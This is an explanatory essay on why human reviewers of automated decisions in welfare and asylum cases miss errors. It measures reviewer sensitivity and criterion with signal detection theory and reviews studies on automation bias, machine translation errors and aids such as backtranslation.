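# Why human reviewers miss errors in automated decisions: language gaps, explanation quality and working conditions

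## What a human reviewer does and how error detection is measured

Public bodies use human review as a safeguard when software helps them decide individual cases. An automated decision is a decision, or a recommendation that a person must confirm, that software produces about one case, such as a welfare claim, an asylum application, a job application or a police check. The reviewer checks that decision and can change or reject it. The affected person is the one whose benefit, status, liberty or other interest depends on it. European Union law and other rules require this kind of human oversight for high-risk uses because a person is expected to catch the software's errors.

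Whether reviewers catch errors is an empirical question. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to the process does not by itself improve outcomes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests observing directly whether reviewers detect wrong outputs, step in when they should and override accurately. This requires knowing what reviewers do day to day and counting their successes and failures in a way that does not mislead.

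### One refusal, step by step

In an invented case, a woman claims housing benefit from a city office that works in Dutch. Her bank statement shows three payments of €400 from a cousin, and she encloses a letter in Tigrinya explaining that the money is a loan. Loans do not count as income under the scheme, but the software counts the €1,200 as earnings and wrongly recommends refusing the claim. The reviewer has to catch this error but reads only Dutch and some English.

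The reviewer starts by reading the output and its explanation, which can be anything that gives grounds for the decision, such as written reasons, highlighted factors or references to pages in the file. If the explanation names the three payments and the dates, he knows what to look up. If it is only "income above the limit", he has nothing to test, because those words just repeat the result. A technical reason in English that he half understands leaves him in much the same position.

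Next, the reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the output. He can't use the software's own calculation for this, because repeating it gives the same result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, split the joint work of person and machine into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They point out that a person may have to decide solely on input from automated functions that he cannot evaluate independently, in which case his presence adds little. In the housing case, the letter is independent evidence. But there is a language gap, a mismatch between a language that the reviewer or the affected person reads well and the language of the file, the decision or the explanation. A reviewer who skips the letter has only the bank statement, which is the same evidence the software had.

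The reviewer then compares the letter with the software's finding. If the office's machine translation has "paid me" where the woman wrote "lent me", the letter will appear to agree with the software, and he will have more grounds for confidence than if he had never opened it. A fluent explanation can also mislead him, even without a translation error. If the screen offers "regular payments consistent with undeclared work" before he has looked at the file, he will read the statement with that explanation in mind. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this as anchoring, in which seeing a system's output first makes someone selectively aware of the information that fits it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated such a process by having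 participants judge defendants, and found that incorrect algorithmic support affected their judgments.

Three easily confused terms describe what can go wrong at this point. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without enough independent checking. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, whatever the reason. Selective adherence is following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For example, a reviewer who suspects newcomers of hiding income might approve this refusal but question an identical one against someone who isn't a newcomer.

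After the comparison, the reviewer decides whether he has enough doubt to reject the recommendation. A language gap can raise or lower the amount of doubt he requires. He may treat everything in the Tigrinya letter as unproven and accept the refusal, or he may routinely send back every file that contains a foreign-language document. In both cases, his decision no longer depends on what the letter says.

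Finally, the reviewer has to correct the income figure, record why, and make sure the right notice goes out. A poor explanation makes this step harder too, because he won't know which entry to correct if he can't tell which one produced the refusal. If he has to record his reason in a language he writes badly, he may also leave out the detail that the next official needs.

### Four places where language enters

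Language matters at four points in a case, and a reviewer may cope well at some and badly at others, so it is too simple to ask only whether the reviewer and the affected person share a language.

The affected person's own statements come first, in a letter, a form or an interview, perhaps through an interpreter. A separate case file holds medical reports, official records, colleagues' notes and translations of all of these. The language of the decision and its explanation depends on the software supplier and the office. The notice sent to the affected person may be in a language she cannot read.

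An error can pass from one of these places to another and no longer be recognizable as a language error. If an interpreter mistranslates a sentence in an interview and an official writes it down in good Dutch, a later reviewer reads it without difficulty and would sincerely say that he has no language problem with the case.

Unlike the rest, the notice arrives after the review is over, so an unreadable one cannot cause the reviewer to miss anything. But it can stop the woman from objecting to what he missed, and she is the only person in the process who knows first-hand that her cousin expects the money back.

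### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for rejecting

Researchers have used signal detection theory, first developed to explain how people pick out faint signals from noise, to measure how well reviewers detect errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for applying it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The "signal" is a wrong automated decision, and the response measured is whether the reviewer rejects the decision.

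The two main measures of error detection are proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong automated decisions that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct automated decisions that the reviewer rejects. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The theory supposes that every file leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion, and that he rejects when the amount passes a threshold. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold lets some errors through and stops some good decisions. Two quantities describe the situation:

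d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer tells wrong decisions from correct ones, regardless of how readily the reviewer rejects decisions in general. It is the distance between the distributions of suspicion for wrong and correct decisions, in units of their spread. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects wrong and correct decisions at the same rate. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting a decision. It is the position of the reviewer's threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions, and a lower c means that the reviewer rejects more readily.

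These formulas hold only if the two distributions have equal spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states. In a small sample, a reviewer may reject none of the correct decisions. This gives a false-alarm rate of zero, which has no finite z score, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating. For example, the perception study *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* used a log-linear correction for such cases.

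A deeper difficulty is that measuring error detection requires knowing which decisions were wrong. For the housing claim, the rules determine this once the facts are clear. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, and they accept that this requires choosing a standard, because nobody can count how often a reviewer spots unfairness until someone defines it.

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 automated decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

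| Reviewer | Wrong decisions rejected (of 100) | Correct decisions rejected (of 900) | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 15.0% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 7.6% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 13.0% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

A has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and c is (1.28 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.51.

B and C both let 60 errors through, but B tells wrong decisions from correct ones almost exactly as well as A does and only wants much more evidence before rejecting. If B adopted A's criterion and changed nothing else, B would reject about 59 of the wrong decisions and 93 of the correct ones, which is practically A's record. A head of department who looked only at missed errors would send B and C on the same course instead of looking into why B is reluctant to reject. Perhaps each rejection means extra paperwork, or nobody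 has said how much doubt is enough.

C, by contrast, rejects correct decisions as often as A does but finds a third fewer errors. Encouraging C to reject more decisions would catch more errors, but to reach 60 hits at the present sensitivity, C would have to reject about 197 correct decisions, more than double A's 90. Those rejections also harm people, since a reviewer who overturns a correct grant takes a benefit away from someone entitled to it. C needs a better way to tell correct decisions from wrong ones, such as a file in a language C can read or an explanation that identifies the payments in question.

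(C's criterion also comes out higher than A's, although both reject 10% of correct decisions. The reason is that c runs from the midpoint between the two distributions, and when the distributions move closer together the midpoint moves too.)

Overall accuracy cannot replace the two measures. If every rejected error and every accepted correct decision counts as a success, A scores 870 out of 1,000, B 904 and C 850. Someone who accepted everything without opening a file would score 900, more than A or C. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that simple accuracy figures often confound sensitivity with bias.

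The figure that an office can most easily pull out of its own records is the override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change or reject, whether rightly or wrongly. If p is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, then

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

which is one equation with two unknowns, or three if the office does not know how often its software errs. C's 13% illustrates the trouble. Another reviewer could arrive at the same 130 rejections by picking files at random, which would take in about 13 of the errors and 117 correct decisions, for a d′ of zero. An excellent reviewer could also arrive at 130, with 94 errors and 36 correct decisions, for a d′ of 3.31. The rate can move, too, when the reviewer has not changed at all. If better software halved the number of errors to 50 in 1,000, A's override rate would fall from 15% to 12.5%, and an anxious manager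 might conclude that A had grown careless. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accordingly warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, and asks for qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

### When the larger errors get fewer corrections

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment that bears closely on whether reviewers stop the worst mistakes, even if they miss small ones. The 292 participants, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had scored in a national mathematics test, as a percentile rank, from a profile of nine characteristics such as family background and favourite subject. Participants received a recommendation either from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters had matched the two so that they almost never differed by more than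 two percentiles, and they told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. 108 participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it first. Nobody learned during the experiment how accurate the predictions had been.

The 184 participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them. But their changes made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 where nobody could intervene. Sele and Chugunova then looked separately at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did intervene, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*,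 Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an emergency brake.

The gap of four percentage points is small, and I would not conclude from it that reviewers tend to correct the wrong recommendations. More importantly, participants did not adjust recommendations with large errors more often than the others. If an adjustment counts as a rejection and a large error as the signal, d′ is about −0.1, which is effectively zero. This comparison is loose because the other recommendations also had errors, though smaller ones. The participants looked busy but could barely tell which recommendations most needed their attention.

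The study's design may explain this, because participants saw only the information the model had. When a student's score was far from what the profile suggested, the profile was as misleading for the participant as for the model. A benefits reviewer who has the claimant's letter and can read it could do better. Sele and Chugunova note that expertise and access to information might change the result. They also found that participants adjusted the model's recommendations as often as human ones but by smaller amounts, which they interpret as a sign of automation bias. In their blog summary, they instead describe participants as less likely to adjust the model's recommendations, but the regressions in the journal article do not support this.

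Weak discrimination turns up well beyond this one task. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. Where a person's first judgment differed from the AI's advice, people rejected the advice 80% of the time if it was wrong. That sounds impressive until one sees that they also rejected it 66% of the time when it was right. As a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, those pooled figures give a d′ of roughly 0.4, for disagreements only. (Berger and colleagues define a hit the other way round, as following correct advice, so a positive c in their paper means reluctance to accept and not reluctance to reject.)

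People in these datasets were more stubborn than deferential, which doesn't fit well with the usual account of automation bias. The order of events may explain the difference. Someone who has already formed a view can hold on to it, but the housing reviewer saw "refuse" on the screen when he opened the file, before he had formed a view.

### What the reviewer needs

The measures can show that a reviewer resembles B or C, but not why. A list of what the job requires helps explain that. Sterz and colleagues, a group from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four conditions that the overseer must meet.

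- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An override button does not count if nobody processes what the reviewer enters. Sterz and colleagues call such things pseudo-options.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
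- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly. Their example of failure is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and uses the power to override against high-ranking applicants of colour.

On this account, a reviewer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective reviewer is one who also has the right intentions. In the housing case, if the office gave the reviewer a mistranslated letter and no way to know it was mistranslated, he lacked epistemic access, and he is not to blame for the wrong refusal merely because his name is on the file.

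The conditions do not correspond exactly to d′ and c. Poor epistemic access should mostly lower sensitivity. Intentions can shift the criterion. Sterz and colleagues plausibly suggest that a person who must file a report after each override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a known error stand, as B does. However, their account is a conceptual analysis and does not specify how much of each condition is enough in a given office.

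*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a 2025 research seminar. It describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then monitor again. It treats monitoring as signal detection. The overseer looks for cues, which are pieces of information that point to a problem, such as an amount on a bank statement that does not match the explanation. The overseer gathers cues until there are enough to justify intervening.

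Monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the person notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires that the person has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the action is feasible with the time and resources available. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework on four cases in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. These were documentation exercises, so they don't yet show whether reviewers who work under the framework catch more errors.

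In the housing claim, it separates three failures that all end with the reviewer accepting the refusal. If the office never scanned the letter, the cue was unavailable. If the letter was on page 40 of the file and the reviewer had no reason to look there, he failed to detect the cue. If he found the letter and the translation said "paid", he detected the cue but misread it, and this is the only one of the three failures that better machine translation would help with.

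## Checking a text in a language the reviewer cannot read well

When machine translation turns "lent me" into "paid me", nothing in the Dutch text reveals the mistake, because the sentence is grammatical and fits the bank statement. The housing reviewer can judge how well it reads, but to check whether the translation is accurate he would have to compare it with the Tigrinya, which he can't read.

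Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how well formed a translation is in its own language, from adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning it keeps. Fluency errors include wrong verb endings and phrases that no native speaker would use, while adequacy errors omit, add or change meaning.

Suppose the woman also writes, "My brother does not live with me." A translation that reads "My brother not lives by me" has a fluency error, but the reviewer will understand it. If the translation drops the negation, he reads "My brother lives with me", which is correct English with the opposite meaning. The scheme counts the wages of everyone in the household, so the software adds the brother's pay and recommends refusing a claim that the office should grant. A conscientious reviewer who opens the letter to check will find the same wrong sentence, because he and the software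 use the same translation.

### What people notice without the source language

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., coped with translation errors. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they read a short Spanish message with its English translation, judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. They rated their confidence in that choice before learning whether it was right.

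The first and last translations were accurate. In the two middle rounds, each participant saw one of three kinds of error: fluency errors, adequacy errors that did not affect the choice of picture, or adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong picture. In one example of the third kind, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs of many languages ("Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas"), but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." One picture showed lettering on the floor by an elevator, and the other showed sticky notes on which visitors had written their favourite foreign words. The translation pointed to the sticky notes instead of the lettering on the floor.

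The results depended on how well people knew Spanish. In the table, a group counts as noticing a type of error if it rated translations with that error significantly lower than correct ones.

| Spanish proficiency | Participants | Errors noticed | Choice of picture after a misleading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Less accurate |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Less accurate |
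| High | 36 | All three kinds | No significant difference |

The people with no Spanish did not even mark down the clumsy English, although native English speakers had spotted it when the researchers tried out the material. The small sample may partly explain this, since the 63 people were split across three conditions, with about 21 in each. There were only 36 fluent readers, so their results do not show that they were immune to misleading errors. The result for the large middle group is firmer and should worry an office more. A reviewer with some school Spanish will catch the awkward sentences, and may therefore believe he is checking the translation, but will still miss the errors that change the outcome.

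Participants with less Spanish were also less confident in their choices, so blind trust in the software does not explain their overreliance well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that non-bilingual users relied on bad translations because they had no way to evaluate them and did not know what else to do. Participants who lost points to misleading errors more often reported comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who couldn't read the Spanish. The task may have exaggerated the problem, because participants had to choose a picture and could not ask for a translator. A benefits reviewer may be able to ask for one, but only if he realizes he needs one.

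The errors also slightly affected whether people wanted to use the tool again, and bad English put them off at least as much as a mistake that had made them lose a point. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 3.00 after adequacy errors without consequences, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after fluency errors.

### Aids for someone who reads only the original

The aid that can help depends on whether the reviewer can read the original or the translation. A Dutch official who wants to send the woman a machine-translated notice can read the original but not the translation. Two experiments put people in this position.

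*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with one of two aids. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate, a high share because the researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences.

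Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, analysed the decisions of 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each participant decided whether Spanish translations of 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Bilingual annotators judged half of the translations safe. Participants made each decision twice, once alone and once with one of four aids, and 18 people used each aid.

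If we treat sending a translation for review as rejecting it, we can calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each aid from the counts in the Spanish study's appendix. The table pools the participants in each group and shows both rates before and after they saw the aid.

| Aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 47% → 54% | 27% → 25% | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.35 → 0.28 |
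| Model's explanation | 53% → 68% | 27% → 31% | 0.68 → 0.97 | 0.27 → 0.01 |
| Backtranslation | 51% → 62% | 31% → 19% | 0.52 → 1.19 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| Question-answer table | 54% → 69% | 22% → 15% | 0.86 → 1.53 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

Quality estimation software estimates how good a translation is without using a reference translation. In the physician study, the software reduced its scores to three labels: consistent with the source, keeping most of the meaning, or keeping only some of it. The labels raised the physicians' average from 11.2 to 19.6 on a measure that adds points for right decisions and subtracts them for wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence. But of the nine translations that could have caused moderate to life-threatening harm, the software labelled two as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning. Only 53% of the physicians who saw the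 labels rejected a dangerous translation of instructions for taking two antibiotics.

Error highlights apply quality estimation to individual words. In the Spanish study, software coloured suspected errors and graded them as minor, major or critical. This was the only aid that did not improve accuracy significantly, which is understandable because the colours marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. Participants also found highlights the most tiring of the four aids.

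Backtranslation means translating a translation back into the original language, so that someone who reads only that language can compare the two versions. Of the physicians who saw a backtranslation, 94% rejected the antibiotic instructions. They also rejected a bad translation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" 91% of the time, compared with 37% for the physicians who had quality labels. However, the quality-label group did better on the good translations, and the backtranslation group's overall score rose only slightly, from 7.9 to 8.6. A lower threshold for rejecting translations would produce this pattern. The physicians may have become warier without getting much better at telling good translations from bad ones, but the score combines decisions with confidence, so it can't confirm this.

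In the Spanish study, by contrast, backtranslation raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, so it improved sensitivity. This may be because most of the bad translations in that study contained a single planted change in an otherwise good sentence, which shows up clearly in the backtranslation. Real medical sentences translated into Chinese probably produce noisier backtranslations.

Noise is a basic weakness of back-translation because the text is translated twice, out of English and back again, and either translation can be wrong. The second translation can hide an error in the first. Suppose an English-speaking office writes "We have received your appeal" and the software chooses "atractivo", a Spanish word for appeal in the sense of attractiveness. Translated back, "atractivo" can become "appeal" again, so the official sees the original sentence and no sign of the mistake.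 The second translation can also introduce an error. "Su solicitud" is a correct translation of "your application", but "su" can also mean "his", "her" or "their", so the official may get back "her application" and reject a translation that was fine.

Backtranslation can also give people unwarranted confidence. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier hotel-booking experiment in which it greatly increased users' confidence but did not improve the translations. In their own study, most physicians approved a bad translation of a warning to avoid certain painkillers, whether they saw a backtranslation (31% rejected it) or a quality label (23% rejected it).

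The third aid in the Spanish study was a language model's assessment of the translation's quality in one or two sentences. It raised the hit rate by about as much as any other aid, but it also raised false alarms, and much of the effect was a drop in the criterion from 0.27 to almost zero. With this explanation, participants switched from a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, more often than with the other aids (7.2% for backtranslation). They still rated it as helpful as backtranslation, at 4.39 out of 5.

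Question-answer tables break the comparison into smaller pieces. A language model writes questions about the original sentence and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. The screen shows the answers side by side, in one colour if they match and another if they don't. For the sentence about the brother, a question might be "Who does not live with the claimant?" If the backtranslation has lost the negation, the second answer should differ from the first. The reader still has to interpret the difference, but knows which part of the sentence to check.

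The group with these tables finished with the highest accuracy, 77%, and Ki and colleagues rank the tables first. But the margin over backtranslation is not statistically significant, and the group with tables was already ahead before it saw any. Both aids raised d′ by about 0.67. The paper's accuracy gains of 18.7% for backtranslation and 16.1% for tables are relative, and both amount to about 11 percentage points. The tables also depend on a backtranslation for half of their answers, so an error that backtranslation hides will be hidden in the table as well. Even with the best of these aids, participants judged three in ten of the bad translations safe to share.

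### When the reviewer reads only the translation

The housing reviewer has the opposite problem: he can read the Dutch translation but not the original Tigrinya letter. Translating the Dutch back into Tigrinya would give him a second text he can't read. If that text were then translated into Dutch, he would be comparing two Dutch texts without checking either against the woman's letter. Ki and colleagues accept that backtranslation does not suit readers in this position. An office that installed it to help with foreign-language evidence would have picked a tool for people who can read the original but not the translation.

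*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 participants who listened to French passages and read machine translations in English. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation before a separate program used the English text to answer a question. Participants earned 12 points for a correct answer, minus a share for each sentence replaced, and lost 6 points for a wrong answer. The best strategy was therefore to replace only the one sentence that mattered. Over 16 passages, participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at finding that sentence, while those with basic French did not and increasingly replaced sentences that didn't need it.

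This seems more hopeful for people with partial knowledge than the museum result, where "some" Spanish gave no protection against misleading errors. But the museum visitors encountered only two flawed translations, while the French listeners had 16 rounds of feedback to learn from. A reviewer gets such feedback only if somebody later has the translation checked and tells him the outcome. The result is also partly circular, because Han and colleagues sorted people into proficiency groups partly by how well they had rated translations during the experiment.

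Some participants also received one of two aids, and here the highlights were on English text that they could read.

| Aid | Program's answers correct | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People who saw highlights tended to send off whatever the software had highlighted. They fixed more of the important errors but lost points for unnecessary replacements. In an office, the same habit would lead to many requests for human translation, which may still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal has serious consequences. The highlights were also better than an office could expect, because the software had access to a correct English version.

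Transcripts were most helpful to intermediate listeners, who averaged 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 without. Fluent listeners did worse with a transcript, possibly because they read it and stopped listening carefully. Each average comes from only four to seven people, so I would treat them as suggestions to test in a larger study. These results offer little to a reviewer who knows no Tigrinya, and Han and colleagues leave open how to support people with no knowledge of the source language.

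### Working in a second language

Many reviewers can partly read the language of the text they check. The housing reviewer, for example, reads some English. If the software's explanation is in English, he may ask an AI assistant to simplify it or to help him write his reasons. He then has to judge whether he has understood the explanation and whether his own wording is right.

People can easily overrate their ability in a language they don't know well. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 234 people who spoke English as a second language learned eight recent slang terms and used them in messages to an imaginary friend. Some had no help, and others had a dictionary entry, an AI definition, an AI explanation of usage, or an AI rewrite of an example in simpler English. Native speakers then rated the messages. The explanation of usage improved every rating compared with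 no help. The simpler rewrite made the writers more confident but did not reliably improve their messages.

The writers also had trouble noticing when the help was wrong. "Reheat nachos" is slang for producing a lesser version of earlier work, but the AI defined it literally, and one participant wrote about a pizza that seemed to have been reheated. No form of help made participants significantly better at judging whether somebody else had used a term appropriately. Slang is very different from the language of benefit law, and official vocabulary changes more slowly. The risk that seems most likely to carry over is that readers think they understand a simplified text because it is easy to read, even if the simplification has removed a condition or an exception.

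The reviewer's own English may also affect the quality of the help he gets from a language model. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) sent 5,000 English requests of varying fluency to 34 models. The models did not repeat spelling mistakes from the requests, but requests with poorer vocabulary or organisation got answers with the same weaknesses. A one-point improvement in one aspect of a request's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The effect is small, and the study measured it using software-written imitations of non-native English, with another model grading the answers. But a reviewer who gets a worse answer for this reason has no way to know, because he never sees the answer a fluent colleague would have got.

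### Quality differs between languages

Results for Spanish, Chinese and French may not hold for Tigrinya, because language software does not work equally well in every language. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier test of discharge instructions in which 2% of the sentences Google translated into Spanish, and 8% of those it translated into Chinese, risked clinically significant harm. Software has enormous amounts of text to learn from in both languages.

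*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a project of government AI institutes and offices from several countries, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The testers used prompts meant to elicit harmful or unlawful help, and human annotators judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, with most languages somewhat behind English. Invented or meaningless content was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One Telugu answer turned into an incomprehensible biography of a film star and then switched to English. Gibberish like this is easy to notice. However, while preparing the prompts, the Canadian team also found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy correction. An official who reads neither language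 would not notice this.

The project also compared the human annotators with a third language model, used as an automatic judge. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean and 5% or less in the other four languages. Japanese had the highest rate even though it has plenty of training text, which suggests that automatic checks can also fail in languages with plenty of training text. Some of the differences may come from the annotators, since most languages had only a few and each team judged its own language.

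The percentages come from tests on safety prompts, not translations or benefit decisions, and both models now have newer successors, so we can't use them to judge precisely how well translation software would work in a public office. But they are a reason to distrust a quality estimate tested in only one language. An office that buys software to mark doubtful translations needs to know how often the marks are right for Tigrinya, and it can't infer that from a good result for Spanish.

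### No direct test with officials

No published experiment appears to have had officials review the same automated decisions in different languages. The translation studies are the closest evidence, and how well their findings apply here depends on the claim they are used to support.

A reader who can understand only the translation can't detect an error that reads fluently but misstates the original, whether that reader is a museum visitor or a senior caseworker. The translation alone doesn't contain the information needed to spot the error, and training in benefit law won't change that. The physicians wrote this kind of instruction themselves, and many still approved dangerous translations.

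The hit rates in these studies do not carry over to benefits reviewers. Participants knew that their task was to judge translations, and about half of the translations in the physician and Spanish studies were bad. A benefits reviewer is deciding whether someone qualifies for help with rent and may not think about the translation at all, which would make him miss more errors. But he may also have a population register that gives the brother a different address, and then he could catch the missing negation without knowing any Tigrinya. Participants also did not see a recommendation such as "refuse" before they started reading. If the recommendation rests on the same mistranslation, the translation and the recommendation will look like two independent reasons to refuse, and nobody has measured how that affects reviewers.

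In the missing experiment, researchers would take a set of automated decisions whose correct outcomes they know, some of them wrong, and prepare each case file in two versions, one in the officials' own language and one through machine translation. Every official would review some cases in each version and no case twice. Researchers could separately vary the language of the explanation to see how much an explanation in the officials' own language makes up for a file they can't read. A fall in d′ for the translated files would mean that officials had lost information they needed. If only c changed, the presence of a foreign language would have made them either more suspicious or more reluctant to intervene.

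The study would also be a manageable size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 reviews of wrong decisions in each version. Forty officials could provide these by each reviewing ten wrong decisions per version, and they would also review correct decisions so that researchers could measure false alarms. Careful researchers would collect somewhat more reviews, because one official's answers tend to resemble each other.

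## Judging a case through translation or language-recognition software

In many asylum cases, the applicant's own account is the main evidence, and the official who decides the case reads it in translation. Members of the German parliament describe the interview and its written record as the basis for the decision in their preamble to the Bundesregierung's *Fragen zum Einsatz von Dolmetscherinnen und Dolmetschern* (2024), the federal government's answer to their question about interpreters. An error in that record can hide a fact. It can also make the applicant's account seem inconsistent, because officials test an account by comparing its versions.

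### How one wrong word becomes a contradiction

In another invented case, an Afghan man applies for asylum in an English-speaking country. His sister and her husband lived with him until armed men came one night and took the husband away. He writes this down in Dari, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". English requires one or the other, and the translation software uses the wrong one: "My sister and her husband lived with me. The men came at night and took her away."

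Months later he tells the same story in an interview. The interpreter translates it correctly, and the official types "They took my brother-in-law." The file now contains two clear English sentences that contradict each other about the central event. When the official asks why he first wrote that the men took his sister, the man truthfully answers that he never wrote that. Anyone who later reads the file will see an applicant who changed his story and then denied the first version.

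One mistranslated pronoun has made the applicant appear to lie twice. The official read the file carefully, noticed the discrepancy and drew a reasonable conclusion, since both sentences seemed to be the applicant's own. An official who skimmed the file might have missed the discrepancy and believed him. The official could discover the mistake only with the Dari text and someone to read it. If an interpreter had misheard a date instead, the official could check the original only if the office had recorded the interview. When an office uses AI to summarise interviews, details can also change in the summary.

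Benton (2020), in *Speak English*, describes a similar process in the US asylum system. Trauma and memory loss already make it hard for applicants to give an orderly account. Inaccurate interpretation adds more inconsistencies, which damage their credibility and can lead to a refusal. Benton makes a legal argument and does not count how often this happens, which would be difficult because a wrong date looks the same in the record whether it came from a lie, a failing memory or the interpreter.

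Benton also describes the case of Jakelin Caal, a seven-year-old from Guatemala who died in US custody in 2018. Hours earlier, her father had signed an English form stating she was in good health. He spoke Q'eqchi', an indigenous language, and had heard the form only in Spanish, which he barely spoke. Nobody offered him a Q'eqchi' interpreter, and he did not know he could ask for one.

In Tünews international's *Translation during interviews*, Germany's asylum authority, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), explains that an official may interrupt an interview and consult another interpreter if difficulties arise. This helps when people visibly struggle to understand each other, but not when a fluent translation contains a mistake, because nobody has a reason to interrupt.

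### Machine translation in US refugee vetting

The best-documented official use of machine translation in immigration is translating social media posts. In 2019, the news outlet ProPublica reported on an internal manual of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which the International Refugee Assistance Project had obtained through a public records request. In the manual, the agency called free online services such as Google Translate "the most efficient approach" to foreign-language posts and gave officers step-by-step instructions.

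USCIS acknowledged that automatic translation services might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language, and left each officer to decide when to ask for an expert translator. An officer who can't read a post therefore has to recognise when its translation is wrong. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told ProPublica that this was unlikely to work. A draft USCIS review of one pilot programme had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient", and a June 2016 review had found that two cases with potentially damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker with regional expertise.

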